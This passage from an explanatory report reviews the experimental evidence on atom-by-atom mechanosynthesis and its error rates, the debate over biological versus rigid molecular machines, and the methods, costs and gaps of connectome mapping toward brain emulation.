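Barrera and colleagues first used the method to pull hydrogen atoms off silicon. This is close to the operation that Moriarty had called the most basic, pulling hydrogen atoms off diamond. They calculated that the hydrogen atom's energy is about 2 electronvolts lower on the tool's carbon than on the silicon, which favours the transfer. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts prevents the transfer, but the barrier shrinks to nothing as the surfaces approach each other.

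The team removed single hydrogen atoms much more reliably than it hit the intended ones. A single atom came off in 27 of 28 trials. In the other trial the tool seems to have broken between approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. According to the paper's supplement, only 20 of the 27 atoms were the ones the team had aimed at. When the team tried to remove a second atom to form a pair of bare sites, one atom came off in all 24 trials, 21 of them in the right place. The chance of getting both atoms right was therefore about 62 percent.

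### Placing carbon

Cowie and colleagues used the same tool to add carbon and tested four steps that build two four-carbon chains side by side. Each success rate includes only attempts that started from the correct result of the previous step.

| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
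| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The last figure is the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 68 to 93 percent. In a separate demonstration, the team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. No chain was longer than four carbon atoms, and both ends of each finished chain were attached to the silicon.

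Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of delivering its carbon. Eleven gave one-off results that the team couldn't explain. One unwanted structure appeared more than once in the fourth step, perhaps because the new carbon had bonded to a neighbouring chain. If so, this could become a bigger problem in denser structures, where each new piece has more neighbours to react with.

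Placing carbon worked much less well on silicon without a hydrogen coating. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on this surface, and it delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, or about 54 percent. Often the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Even a successful delivery could leave the carbon pair in any of three positions. These uncertainties limited the team to about five steps in a row when it wanted a particular arrangement. The yield was probably so much higher on the hydrogen-covered surface because only the two prepared sites there were free to react. This comparison supports Drexler's suggestion to Smalley that designers could control a reaction by arranging the surroundings of the reaction site.

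### Removing silicon

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool so that it would always remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more strongly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule had fewer ways to settle on the surface. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left its carbon behind. Working at 77 kelvin is useful because liquid nitrogen can provide that temperature, while 4 kelvin requires liquid helium.

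Even a perfect record over 163 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A few hundred trials cannot test Drexler's error rate of one in a trillion. The trials measured whether silicon came off, but a removal sometimes also loosened a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface. In one case the team found the stray atom in an image and removed it with another tool, which the paper calls "a preliminary form of error correction". The team also removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to cut an L-shaped pit.

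### How the researchers identify what they have made

An STM image maps electric current, so recognising a carbon pair in one takes interpretation. Moriarty's group learned this from its own work with atomic force microscopes, which measure the force on a probe instead of a current. Around 2013 the group recorded bright lines between molecules where hydrogen bonds, a weak type of attraction, should be. The lines were almost as bright as the carbon–carbon bonds inside the molecules, although the group's calculations gave hydrogen bonds less than a tenth of the electron density of carbon–carbon bonds. Prokop Hapala, Pavel Jelínek and colleagues then showed that a simple model with no hydrogen bonds could produce such lines if the end of the probe could bend as it scanned.

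CBN's researchers check for mistakes of this kind by comparing each image with a simulated one, ruling out other structures by their symmetry, and looking at how the tool itself has changed. In July 2026 they added an independent check. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) put acetylene, a molecule of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon and used electrons from a metal tip to strip off the hydrogen. What remained looked the same as the features that Blue and colleagues had made mechanically, in the same three positions. Higher-voltage pulses could switch it from one position to another, which suggests that all three were the same pair of carbon atoms.

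The evidence for the carbon pairs is therefore good. The four-carbon chains have less support, because nobody had reported them before and no second method has produced them. Their identification depends on how the tool changed, on calculations in which the chain is the most stable arrangement, and on a simulated image that matches the real one except for a dark line that appears only in the simulation. The team attributes the missing line to limited resolution.

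All these results come from one company, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has applied for patents on the method. It keeps the underlying data private but invites requests from academics. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from the cryonics publication Biostasis, supports the research but lists independent replication among its needs. To replicate the results, another laboratory would need the tool molecules and a microscope adapted to hold the silicon probes.

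### Error rates

If each step in a sequence succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For the four steps that Cowie and colleagues tested, the chance is:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

So about 70 percent of attempts to build the two chains would succeed without repairs, not counting mistakes in removing the hydrogen beforehand. A sequence of 100 steps, each with the 93.4 percent success rate of the first, would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts. For an even chance of completing all 100, each step would have to succeed 99.3 percent of the time. For an even chance of completing a million steps, each step would have to fail less than about once in 1.4 million tries.

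Inspection and repair could make such long sequences possible. If the researchers could find and undo every mistake, then at a success rate of 93.4 percent they would need only one extra attempt for about every 14 successful ones. But to have an even chance of completing a million steps at that rate, they could leave only about one mistake in 95,000 uncorrected.

CBN's researchers have reported only simple repairs. Besides removing the stray silicon atom, they can correct some misplaced hydrogen removals by scanning over the bare site, which moves it to the neighbouring silicon atom. MacLean and colleagues suggest that voltage pulses might one day turn a carbon pair that has settled in the wrong position. Cutting out part of a misformed chain without harming its neighbours would probably be harder. In a solid object, each layer would also have to be inspected before the next was added, because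 an STM can image only the surface.

### Speed, tool supply and parallel operation

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms. A single tool that placed two atoms every second would need about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> years to place them all, more than 50,000 times the age of the universe. The real procedure is much slower, because the team takes an image after every approach. Automation would help with this step, and according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory already have an AI system that can manipulate single molecules.

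Each tool molecule currently delivers its two carbon atoms only once and then ends in a bare germanium atom. It weighs about 20 times as much as the carbon it delivers, so placing a gram of carbon would use up about 20 grams of tools. A practical machine would have to reload each used tool with a new carbon pair, keep the pair from reacting too early and confirm that it was in place, without damaging the tool over millions of cycles. Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators have worked out theoretical ways to recharge tools, but the CBN experiments use a fresh tool each time.

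Making a gram in an hour would take about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> tools at one placement a second, or about seven trillion at the million placements a second that Drexler considered. Producing large numbers of probes is probably the easier part. To study the effects of heating, Barrera and colleagues made an array of small silicon points about four thousandths of a millimetre apart. At that spacing, the points needed to make a gram an hour would cover about 110 square kilometres at one placement a second, or about 110 square metres at a million placements a second.

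Controlling a large array of tools is the harder part. Every tool would have to meet its target to within a fraction of an atom's width, while heat and slow drift moved the two surfaces differently. CBN's researchers now correct for drift at one build site by comparing successive images. They can tolerate a tilt of up to about two degrees between the probe and the sample, but only because they use one molecule at a time. If two surfaces a millimetre wide were tilted by 0.1 degrees, the gap between them would be almost 2,000 nanometres wider at one edge than at the other, so a single rigid plate could not bring all its tools to within 50 picometres of their targets. Each tool, or small group of tools, would need its own fine adjustment. Drexler's design avoids some of these difficulties by replacing large microscopes with tiny machines that repeat fixed motions, but someone would first have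 to build those machines.

### Smalley's objections after the experiments

The results answer Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections for the few reactions that CBN has tried. One tool could place a carbon pair because the solid surface held the surrounding atoms in position. The tool also released its carbon in most attempts. The experiments took place in a vacuum, which contradicts Smalley's view that such controlled chemistry needs water. The evidence supports Biostasis's conclusion that in these systems the two finger problems "proved to be design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions".

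Smalley predicted that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. That happened about half the time on bare silicon but less than one time in ten on the prepared surface, even though the tool moved only straight in and out. His remaining objection was that very few reactions would be reliable. So far, the three main CBN papers report removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair and adding a second pair to the first, all on silicon. Biostasis, citing conference abstracts, says the company is now working on carbon groups that include hydrogen. The list is growing, but the general-purpose assemblers that Drexler described would need far more reactions.

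Allis's biography in Somewhereville credits CBN with "resolving a feasibility debate" that had lasted more than three decades. This is fair if the debate was about whether a positioned molecule can make and break chosen bonds. But the National Research Council's doubts in 2006 also covered error rates, speed and energy efficiency. CBN has now measured error rates for a handful of reactions, but it has no comparable evidence on the speed or energy efficiency a factory could reach.

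Jones's objections also remain largely untested. Nobody has used these tools to make a gear, a bearing or any other moving part, so the experiments provide no evidence about friction or about whether the surfaces of diamond machine parts would rearrange. The experiments also took place at low temperatures. By the formula for thermal jitter in the previous section, a tool at 4 kelvin shakes only about a ninth as much as at room temperature. The 77-kelvin trials were somewhat closer to room temperature, but they tested only the removal of silicon.

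The method may be useful well before anyone settles these questions. In *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Durand presents it as a complement to hydrogen removal by STM, which researchers already use to make experimental quantum devices on silicon. Such a device may need only a few precisely placed atoms, so a slow method could be good enough.

Cheap production on a large scale would require machinery that can make more machinery. CBN's tools have not yet made any part of another tool. Its chemists synthesise the tool molecules in ordinary laboratory glassware, and its engineers make the silicon probes by lithography and chemical etching.

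## Living cells and designed proteins as evidence

Living cells make all of their own machinery, which CBN's equipment cannot do, so supporters of molecular manufacturing treat them as an existence proof. In a letter reproduced in Jones's *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Drexler points out that nature's molecular machines build things at a rate of billions of tons a year. He also argues that engineers should eventually do much better, because they can plan ahead and choose stronger materials, while evolution had to work with soft materials and random changes. Nobody disputes that cells contain programmable, self-copying machinery, but people disagree about how much this implies about machines of a very different kind.

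### The ribosome as a programmable machine

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into a strand of messenger RNA. A ribosome reads the strand three letters at a time. Each group of three letters matches an adaptor molecule that carries one of 20 kinds of amino acid. Adaptors drift in at random until one fits. The ribosome then joins that adaptor's amino acid to the growing chain and moves along to the next three letters. The finished chain folds into a shape that depends on the order of its amino acids. The same ribosome can therefore make a different protein from a different strand.

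*Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* (Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini, 2024) reports that a ribosome in the gut bacterium *E. coli* adds about 21 amino acids a second. Its own roughly 55 proteins contain about 7,400 amino acids, so it needs about six minutes to make a second set. A cell cannot double faster than its ribosomes can copy themselves, and it has many other components to make. *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to double. *Fast-Growing Engineered Microbes* gives a doubling time of less than ten minutes for the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest known. However, *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* notes that researchers have mainly seen such speeds for short periods and on rich nutrient mixtures.

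*E. coli* can copy itself about three times as fast as Drexler's example factory would, even though a ribosome performs only 21 operations a second and Drexler considered devices that perform a million. The one-hour copying time in *Nanosystems* is therefore not extraordinary in itself. But rich nutrient mixtures supply the bacterium with many ready-made parts, and a factory would also need suitable raw materials. *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* (Abner, Šverns and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer model in which a cell's doubling time depended more on how many different kinds of component it had than on their total number.

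Cells power this work with ATP, a small molecule that serves as their fuel. Adding one amino acid uses the equivalent of four ATP molecules, according to *GTP before ATP*, and these additions account for about 55 percent of the ATP that *E. coli* uses. If each mole of ATP provides about 50 kilojoules and a mole of amino acids adds about 110 grams to the chain, joining amino acids into a kilogram of protein takes about half a kilowatt-hour. This excludes the energy needed to make the amino acids and run the rest of the cell. Drexler's figure of 1.1 kilowatt-hours of heat per kilogram of product is of the same order, so cells give some support to the idea that molecular machinery can use little energy.

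Living cells do not support Drexler's error rate of one in a trillion. *Translational Fidelity during Bacterial Stresses and Host Interactions* puts the ribosome's error rate at about one wrong amino acid in 10,000, even after several rounds of checking. *Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate* cites measurements across all of *E. coli*'s proteins that average about one in 1,000, and a model in which 20 to 23 percent of new proteins contain at least one mistake. The rate depends on the messenger RNA and on conditions in the cell, and BioNumbers' *Observed error rates in translation* gives a range from one in 20,000 to about one in 330. Cells survive because they hold many copies of most proteins and break down faulty ones. They show that a self-copying system can work with an error rate at least tens of millions of times higher than Drexler's if its design tolerates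 mistakes, though a train of rigid gears might tolerate far fewer.

### From proteins to other materials

The ribosome is programmable partly because all 20 amino acids have the same kinds of reactive ends, so one reaction site can join any of them to any other. Diamond, steel and silicon chips have no such common link. CBN's researchers had to develop and test each of their reactions separately.

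The Foresight Institute's *Debate with Soft Machines continues* records an exchange in which Jones raised a similar objection. He argued that general-purpose manufacturing would be convincing only if some simple code could represent all material things. Genes are such a code for proteins. A computer file can list the position of every atom in a spoon, but the list doesn't specify a sequence of reactions that would make the spoon. Somebody has to find that sequence, and for some objects it may not exist.

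Cells do make some hard materials, such as bone, teeth and shells, by using proteins to control where minerals crystallise. Protein engineers have begun to imitate this by designing proteins that start the growth of calcium carbonate and of zinc oxide, a semiconductor. Soft machinery can therefore make hard products, but in these cases the protein only guides crystals that would form in water anyway, rather than putting each atom in a chosen place.

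### Jones's argument from soft machines

In a comment reproduced in *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), Jones describes his book *Soft Machines* (2004) as essentially a refutation of attempts to justify Drexler's designs by pointing to biology. He thinks cells work well because they differ from those designs.

*The future of nanotechnology* describes three ways that conditions for a nanoscale machine in water differ from those at our scale. Viscosity matters far more than momentum, so the machine moves through water much as a swimmer would move through thick syrup. Surrounding molecules constantly knock it about (Brownian motion). Surfaces also stick together strongly. A submarine shrunk to this size would have to contend with all three effects.

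Cells make use of both Brownian motion and stickiness. Brownian motion carries molecules around the cell, so amino acids reach a ribosome without a conveyor belt. Stickiness holds matching surfaces together once they meet, which lets proteins fold and larger structures assemble themselves. Cells also produce movement with molecules that change shape, whereas an engineer might use pistons and cogs.

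All this requires weak attractions. Jones, in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, describes soft matter as material whose typical interaction energies are comparable to thermal energy. Such attractions form and break constantly, so a part that lands in the wrong place can come loose and bind again elsewhere. The ribosome relies on this for accuracy. An adaptor that doesn't match binds weakly and usually falls off before its amino acid joins the chain. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 140 times the thermal energy at room temperature, so a misplaced carbon atom in diamond stays where it is, and a machine has to find and remove it.

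Jones concluded that evolution has optimised life for the physics of the nanoscale, and that engineers should use soft materials and biological methods. Drexler objected that Jones hadn't proved this, because evolution could not have tested molecular machines that work without water. Jones replied that what counts as optimal depends on the surroundings. He didn't rule out that Drexler's machines would work in an extreme vacuum at 3 kelvin, but thought machines for ordinary conditions were more interesting, especially for medicine.

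A reader of Jones's blog pointed out that Drexler's calculations were for room temperature, and suggested a machine with a dry interior and a carefully controlled boundary with the water outside. Jones doubted that the boundary would last, since proteins in body fluids stick to most surfaces and would clog the machine's valves and filters. Clogging is a serious problem for a device in the bloodstream but a much smaller one for a sealed desktop factory.

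Drexler's broader reply was that engineered machines need not copy biology. In his letter, he expects future systems to differ from cells as much as a jet aircraft differs from a bird, or a telescope from an eye. The comparison fairly answers the claim that life sets the upper limit, but it also weakens the existence proof. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but gave no evidence that a jet engine would work. Freitas and Merkle recommend diamond-like materials because they are stiffer, stronger and less prone to vibration than biological ones, and every such difference makes cells a poorer guide to how the machines would behave. The evidence for stiff, dry machines has to come from the design calculations and from experiments like CBN's.

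### Building with DNA and proteins

In 2004, Jones agreed with Drexler that researchers should pursue soft, biological methods first. He wrote that "experiment will decide" whether these would later lead to hard machines.

In *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, Drexler and Pamlin (2013) set out a staged route from self-assembled DNA and proteins to what they call productive nanosystems. These are nanoscale devices that join small building blocks under programmable control into atomically precise products, a definition that ribosomes fit.

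Some of the first structures came from DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006. *DNA Origami and Its Applications in Synthetic Biology* describes how researchers take a long strand of viral DNA, typically about 7,249 letters long, and add more than 200 short "staple" strands. Each staple matches separate stretches of the long strand and pulls them together, so the DNA folds into a planned shape. Drexler and Pamlin show a self-assembled structure of about half a million atoms. Self-assembly has produced much larger structures than CBN, whose longest carbon chains have four atoms, but it uses weaker materials and gives less control over where each atom goes.

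A DNA structure can also hold parts that don't come from biology. Helmi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable, reproducible platform for molecular electronic technologies*, used DNA to place a single molecule containing a metal atom between two gold particles, each 60 nanometres across, to make an electrical device. Most attempts at such devices have struggled to put one molecule in the right place, but this method succeeded with a high yield. The DNA only positions the parts, which have to be made beforehand.

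Proteins offer more varied chemistry than DNA but are harder to design, because small changes in the sequence can alter the whole shape. AI has made designing them far easier. RFdiffusion, a program released in 2023, starts with a random cloud of amino acids and rearranges it in many small steps until it forms a plausible protein that meets the designer's requirements. Other programs choose a sequence that should fold into that shape and check the prediction. Researchers then order a gene that encodes the sequence and have cells make the protein. They have used such methods to design cages, fibres, sheets and crystals, which could hold reactive molecules in place.

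### Machines that move and assemble

A fabrication tool has to move, but most designed proteins hold a single shape. In *De-novo design of a random protein walker*, Ulčakar, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed six proteins with different numbers of feet, as well as a protein fibre thousandths of a millimetre long for them to walk on. As their feet attach and detach, the walkers wander back and forth along the fibre, with nothing to power or direct them. Walkers with more feet moved faster.

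In *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues (2026) describe Tumbleweed, a walker they assembled from known proteins. It has three legs, each of which grips a particular site on a DNA track only when a certain small molecule is present. By washing different molecules over it in a set order, the team made it walk in a chosen direction and controlled the timing of its steps to within seconds. Each step is 16 nanometres, about the length of a hundred carbon–carbon bonds. Tumbleweed carries no load or chemical tool, and the experimenters have to trigger every step. In Lund University's *Researchers mimic life's own engines*, the lead researcher, Heiner Linke, compares it to a one-year-old who can walk only "while holding someone's hand".

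A machine described by Bath and Turberfield (2025), in *Mechanism for a molecular assembler of sequence-controlled polymers*, is closer to a fabrication tool. It would work like a simplified ribosome made of DNA, and could join building blocks that ribosomes don't use:

1. A DNA tape lists the order of the building blocks. Short blocking strands cover all the instructions that the machine has yet to reach.
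2. An adaptor strand brings the next building block to the uncovered site.
3. The growing chain moves onto the new block, which frees the end of the previous adaptor.
4. An enzyme that copies DNA can now start from the freed end. As it moves along the tape, it pushes off the next blocking strand and uncovers the next instruction.

The machine therefore can't start the next reaction until it has finished the previous one. Bath and Turberfield tested most of this sequence with experiments and simulations, but not the third step, in which the chemical bond forms. Removing a blocking strand took up to 20 minutes to reach half completion. At 20 minutes a step, the machine would be about 25,000 times slower than a ribosome. An earlier DNA machine that ran by itself had joined three building blocks.

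None of these machines comes close to general fabrication. The two walkers don't make anything, and the assembler would make only chains. All three also work in water, so they leave open Jones's question about how soft machines in water would lead to hard machines in a vacuum.

### Drexler on AI and protein design

Drexler proposed in 1981 that designed proteins could form the first molecular machinery for positioning reactive molecules. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that protein design proved remarkably difficult for 40 years, until AI made the obstacle "melt away". He expects design to be the bottleneck again at later stages, with AI determining how fast the work advances.

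He is right about the first obstacle, at least for proteins that hold one shape or bind to a chosen target. Designed enzymes have also improved, but mostly for reactions with low energy barriers, and building diamond-like solids would need much more demanding chemistry. Drexler says that the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. AI learned protein design from a large public collection of known structures. No similar collection exists for diamond-like machine parts, although their stiffness may make them easier to simulate. How far AI could shorten the later stages is part of the broader question of how much it can speed up research, and protein design is only one example.

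### If only biology-like fabrication proves practical

Forecasters could still claim a good deal even if engineers never got beyond soft machines that work in water. Modified cells and protein machinery might cheaply make food, medicines, fibres, fuels, plastics and wood-like building materials, and perhaps help grow some semiconductors and minerals. They would suit work inside the body, where Jones thinks soft machines have the advantage. Production could also grow quickly, since bacteria and algae copy themselves in minutes or hours.

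Fast copying alone would not bring abundance, however, because growing cells soon run out of food. Large-scale output would depend on energy, nutrients, water and space, as it does in farming.

Such a forecast would have to leave out the desktop factory that makes almost any object, along with cheap diamond structures and the tiny mechanical computers in *Nanosystems*. Steel, glass and most electronics would still come from ordinary factories, though these could become much cheaper if robots ran them. Drexler now considers nanotechnology less important to the future than it might seem, partly because advances in robotics and automated research have broadly similar implications.

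## Mapping and preserving the structure of brains

Nobody has yet built a molecular factory, but researchers can already map the whole nervous system of a very small animal. A map of the neurons and the synapses that join them is called a connectome. To upload a person, researchers would need a connectome of that person's brain, and perhaps much chemical detail as well.

### Making a connectome

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres, so most projects use electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual process:

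1. Researchers pump a chemical fixative through the animal's brain as they kill it, which holds the cells in place before they can decay.
2. They stain the brain with heavy metals such as osmium, which stick to membranes and proteins and show up under an electron microscope.
3. They cut the brain into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and image each one. Alternatively, they image the surface of a block, shave off as little as 5 nanometres with a beam of ions, and image the new surface.
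4. Software lines up the images and works out which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belong to the same neuron.
5. People proofread the result.

No animal survives this process, because the fixative stops the chemistry that keeps cells alive. The brain also has to be cut up, since an electron microscope can image only a very thin layer at a time.

*ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake that proofreaders look for: split errors, where the software breaks one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it joins parts of different neurons. Even very rare mistakes matter because fibres are long. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections of 20 nanometres each. If the software had a one in 50,000 chance of losing the fibre at each section, it would trace about 37 percent of such fibres correctly from end to end.

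### What electron microscopy misses

Heavy metals bind to so many kinds of molecule that the images show the shape of almost all structures but little of their chemistry. Researchers usually can't see which receptors a synapse contains, or which ion channels (proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane) a neuron has. Receptors affect how strongly one neuron acts on another, and ion channels affect how readily a neuron fires. Gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically and are only about 2 nanometres wide, are also hard to find.

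Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, add that the number of synapses between two neurons doesn't translate directly into the strength of their connection. A connectome also records a single moment, so it can't show how experience would change the wiring. They call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a brain works.

Software can recover some of the missing chemistry. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) presents a map of a male fruit fly that includes predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. The accuracy of such predictions is limited by the quality of the examples used to train the software.

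### Nervous systems mapped so far

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced its roughly 300 neurons by hand with felt-tip pens on printed images. The FlyWire project published its main paper mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly almost four decades later, in October 2024. The map contains 139,255 proofread neurons. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that the proofreading took 33 years of human work.

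The male fly map followed in September 2026. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it contains 166,700 neurons and is the largest whole-brain connectome to date. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still attached to the brain, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Berg and colleagues ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image the specimen, which had a volume of 0.082 cubic millimetres. Proofreading took about 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year.

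The map is "complete" in that it has nearly every neuron, but it doesn't have nearly every connection. Software detected 312 million places where one neuron receives a signal from another. About 18 percent of these detections were false, and the software missed about 19 percent of the real sites. Only 40 percent of the detected connections had a proofread neuron at both ends. The rest involved loose fragments that had not been attached to a cell. This probably explains why *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports 125 million connections, which is 40 percent of 312 million.

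| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | About 300 | Complete, with about ten datasets |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | Proofread (2024) |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 | Proofread (2026) |
| Larval zebrafish, brain and front of spinal cord | Over 180,000 cell bodies | Traced by software, with proofreading under way |
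| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread by September 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 cells | 104 cells proofread at first release |

The zebrafish would be the first vertebrate with a full connectome. *Fish1* (2025), a dataset from a seven-day-old larva, labels 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory, which electron microscopy alone can't do directly. Another project recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva and then imaged the same animal's brain. Such data can show how wiring relates to activity, which matters for the computer models researchers build from these maps.

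The mouse sample is about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain, so many of its nerve fibres are cut off at its edges. The human sample came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It is less than a millionth of a human brain, yet the images filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

Fly brains are similar enough that Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of the male's neurons to cell types in earlier fly maps. Researchers can therefore combine data from many flies into a model of a typical fly. An upload, however, depends on what makes one brain different from another. A mapping project that filled gaps in one person's brain with data from other people might produce a working human brain without that person's memories. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects the first emulations to be generic for this reason.

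### The cost of a human connectome

Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, puts the cost of the first worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, because rodent neurons are larger and have many more branches. A proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but may need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

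A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one for a billion dollars would require a cost of about $0.01 per neuron, a hundred-thousandth of the present cost of proofreading a rodent neuron. Between the worm and the recent small-animal projects, the cost per neuron fell by a factor of about 165 in roughly four decades. At that rate, a further 100,000-fold fall would take more than 80 years. The field would need much faster progress than it has made so far, which some recent methods could bring.

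The amount of imaging is easier to calculate. A cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>18</sup> cubic nanometres, and a voxel 10 nanometres on each side contains 1,000. A human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres therefore needs:

1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup> / 10<sup>3</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels

At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for the world's total digital storage in 2025. But software can already compress such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce them to about 19 exabytes (1.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> bytes), so storage is probably not the main obstacle.

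Microscope time is a bigger problem. The fastest electron microscopes have 91 beams and, allowing for downtime, image at most about 200 million voxels a second. At that rate, one microscope would need about 190,000 years to image a human brain, and finishing in four years would take about 48,000 microscopes. Advanced microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so the microscopes alone would cost between $24 billion and $480 billion.

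### Estimates for a mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and about 1/2,400 the volume of a human brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, studied what it would take to map a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, the study estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study but say only that proofreading would cost more than $1 billion.

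Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although the same essay elsewhere puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. A simple extrapolation gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would also put a human connectome near $100 billion. These lower estimates assume that software will do nearly all the proofreading.

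### Methods that could cut the cost

PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, generates many possible ways to join the fragments of a neuron, and a second model then checks whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, the system let proofreaders cover up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years, which would cost about $74 million at the $10 an hour that some outsourced proofreaders charge. A result from Google Research supports the time estimate. Google found that training the system on artificial neurons as well as real ones cut its errors by 4.4 percent, which it calculated would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to errors, the total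 would be about 3,600 person-years.

This would make a mouse connectome affordable for a large science project, but proofreading a human brain would still take about nine million person-years and cost nearly $180 billion. Human neurons might also be harder to trace, and the 84-fold gain comes from one dataset. The software would have to become hundreds of times better again to bring proofreading below a billion dollars. AI tools have improved quickly, so this may well happen, but someone would still have to check that the software's remaining mistakes were harmless.

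Software can also make proofreading cheaper. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that learns from human proofreaders' corrections. On the male fly data, it could have provided 90 percent of the value of one proofreading task at 20 percent of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, but this raised the share of connections in the map by only 1.3 percentage points.

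**Expansion microscopy** enlarges the tissue before imaging. Researchers soak fixed tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and the gel swells when they add water. If the tissue grows to 16 times its width, a light microscope that can resolve 250 nanometres can effectively resolve about 16 nanometres. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins to show some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses.

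In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used a version called LICONN to trace neurons in mouse brain tissue, with accuracy similar to that of electron microscopy. They also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, as well as a protein found in gap junctions. Their standard light microscope imaged only about 17 million voxels a second, but it costs far less than a 91-beam electron microscope. Faster light microscopes might match the electron microscope's speed.

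**Protein barcodes** would remove the need to trace every fibre without a break. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes to the brain of a living animal, so that each neuron makes a random combination of marker proteins. They can then match distant fragments of the same neuron by this barcode. With 25 markers, each present or absent, 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, combinations are possible. In a human brain, thousands of neurons would share each one, but only about one neuron in 8,000 would share a barcode with a neuron it connects to. Neurons with the same barcode could usually be told apart by their position.

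The nonprofit E11 Bio is developing protein barcodes for whole mammalian brains. The main difficulty is delivering them to enough cells, since a leading virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Using barcodes for uploading would also require gene therapy throughout a person's brain before death, because only living neurons can make the proteins. The method therefore wouldn't work on brains already in storage.

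### Preserving a brain

A preserved brain could be stored until scanning became cheap. Mapping projects already preserve brain tissue with fixatives, most commonly formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde. These small molecules, called aldehydes, bond to proteins and tie neighbouring ones together, which keeps cells in shape and holds many proteins in place. Expansion microscopy depends on this, because a label can attach to its protein only if the protein is still there and recognisable.

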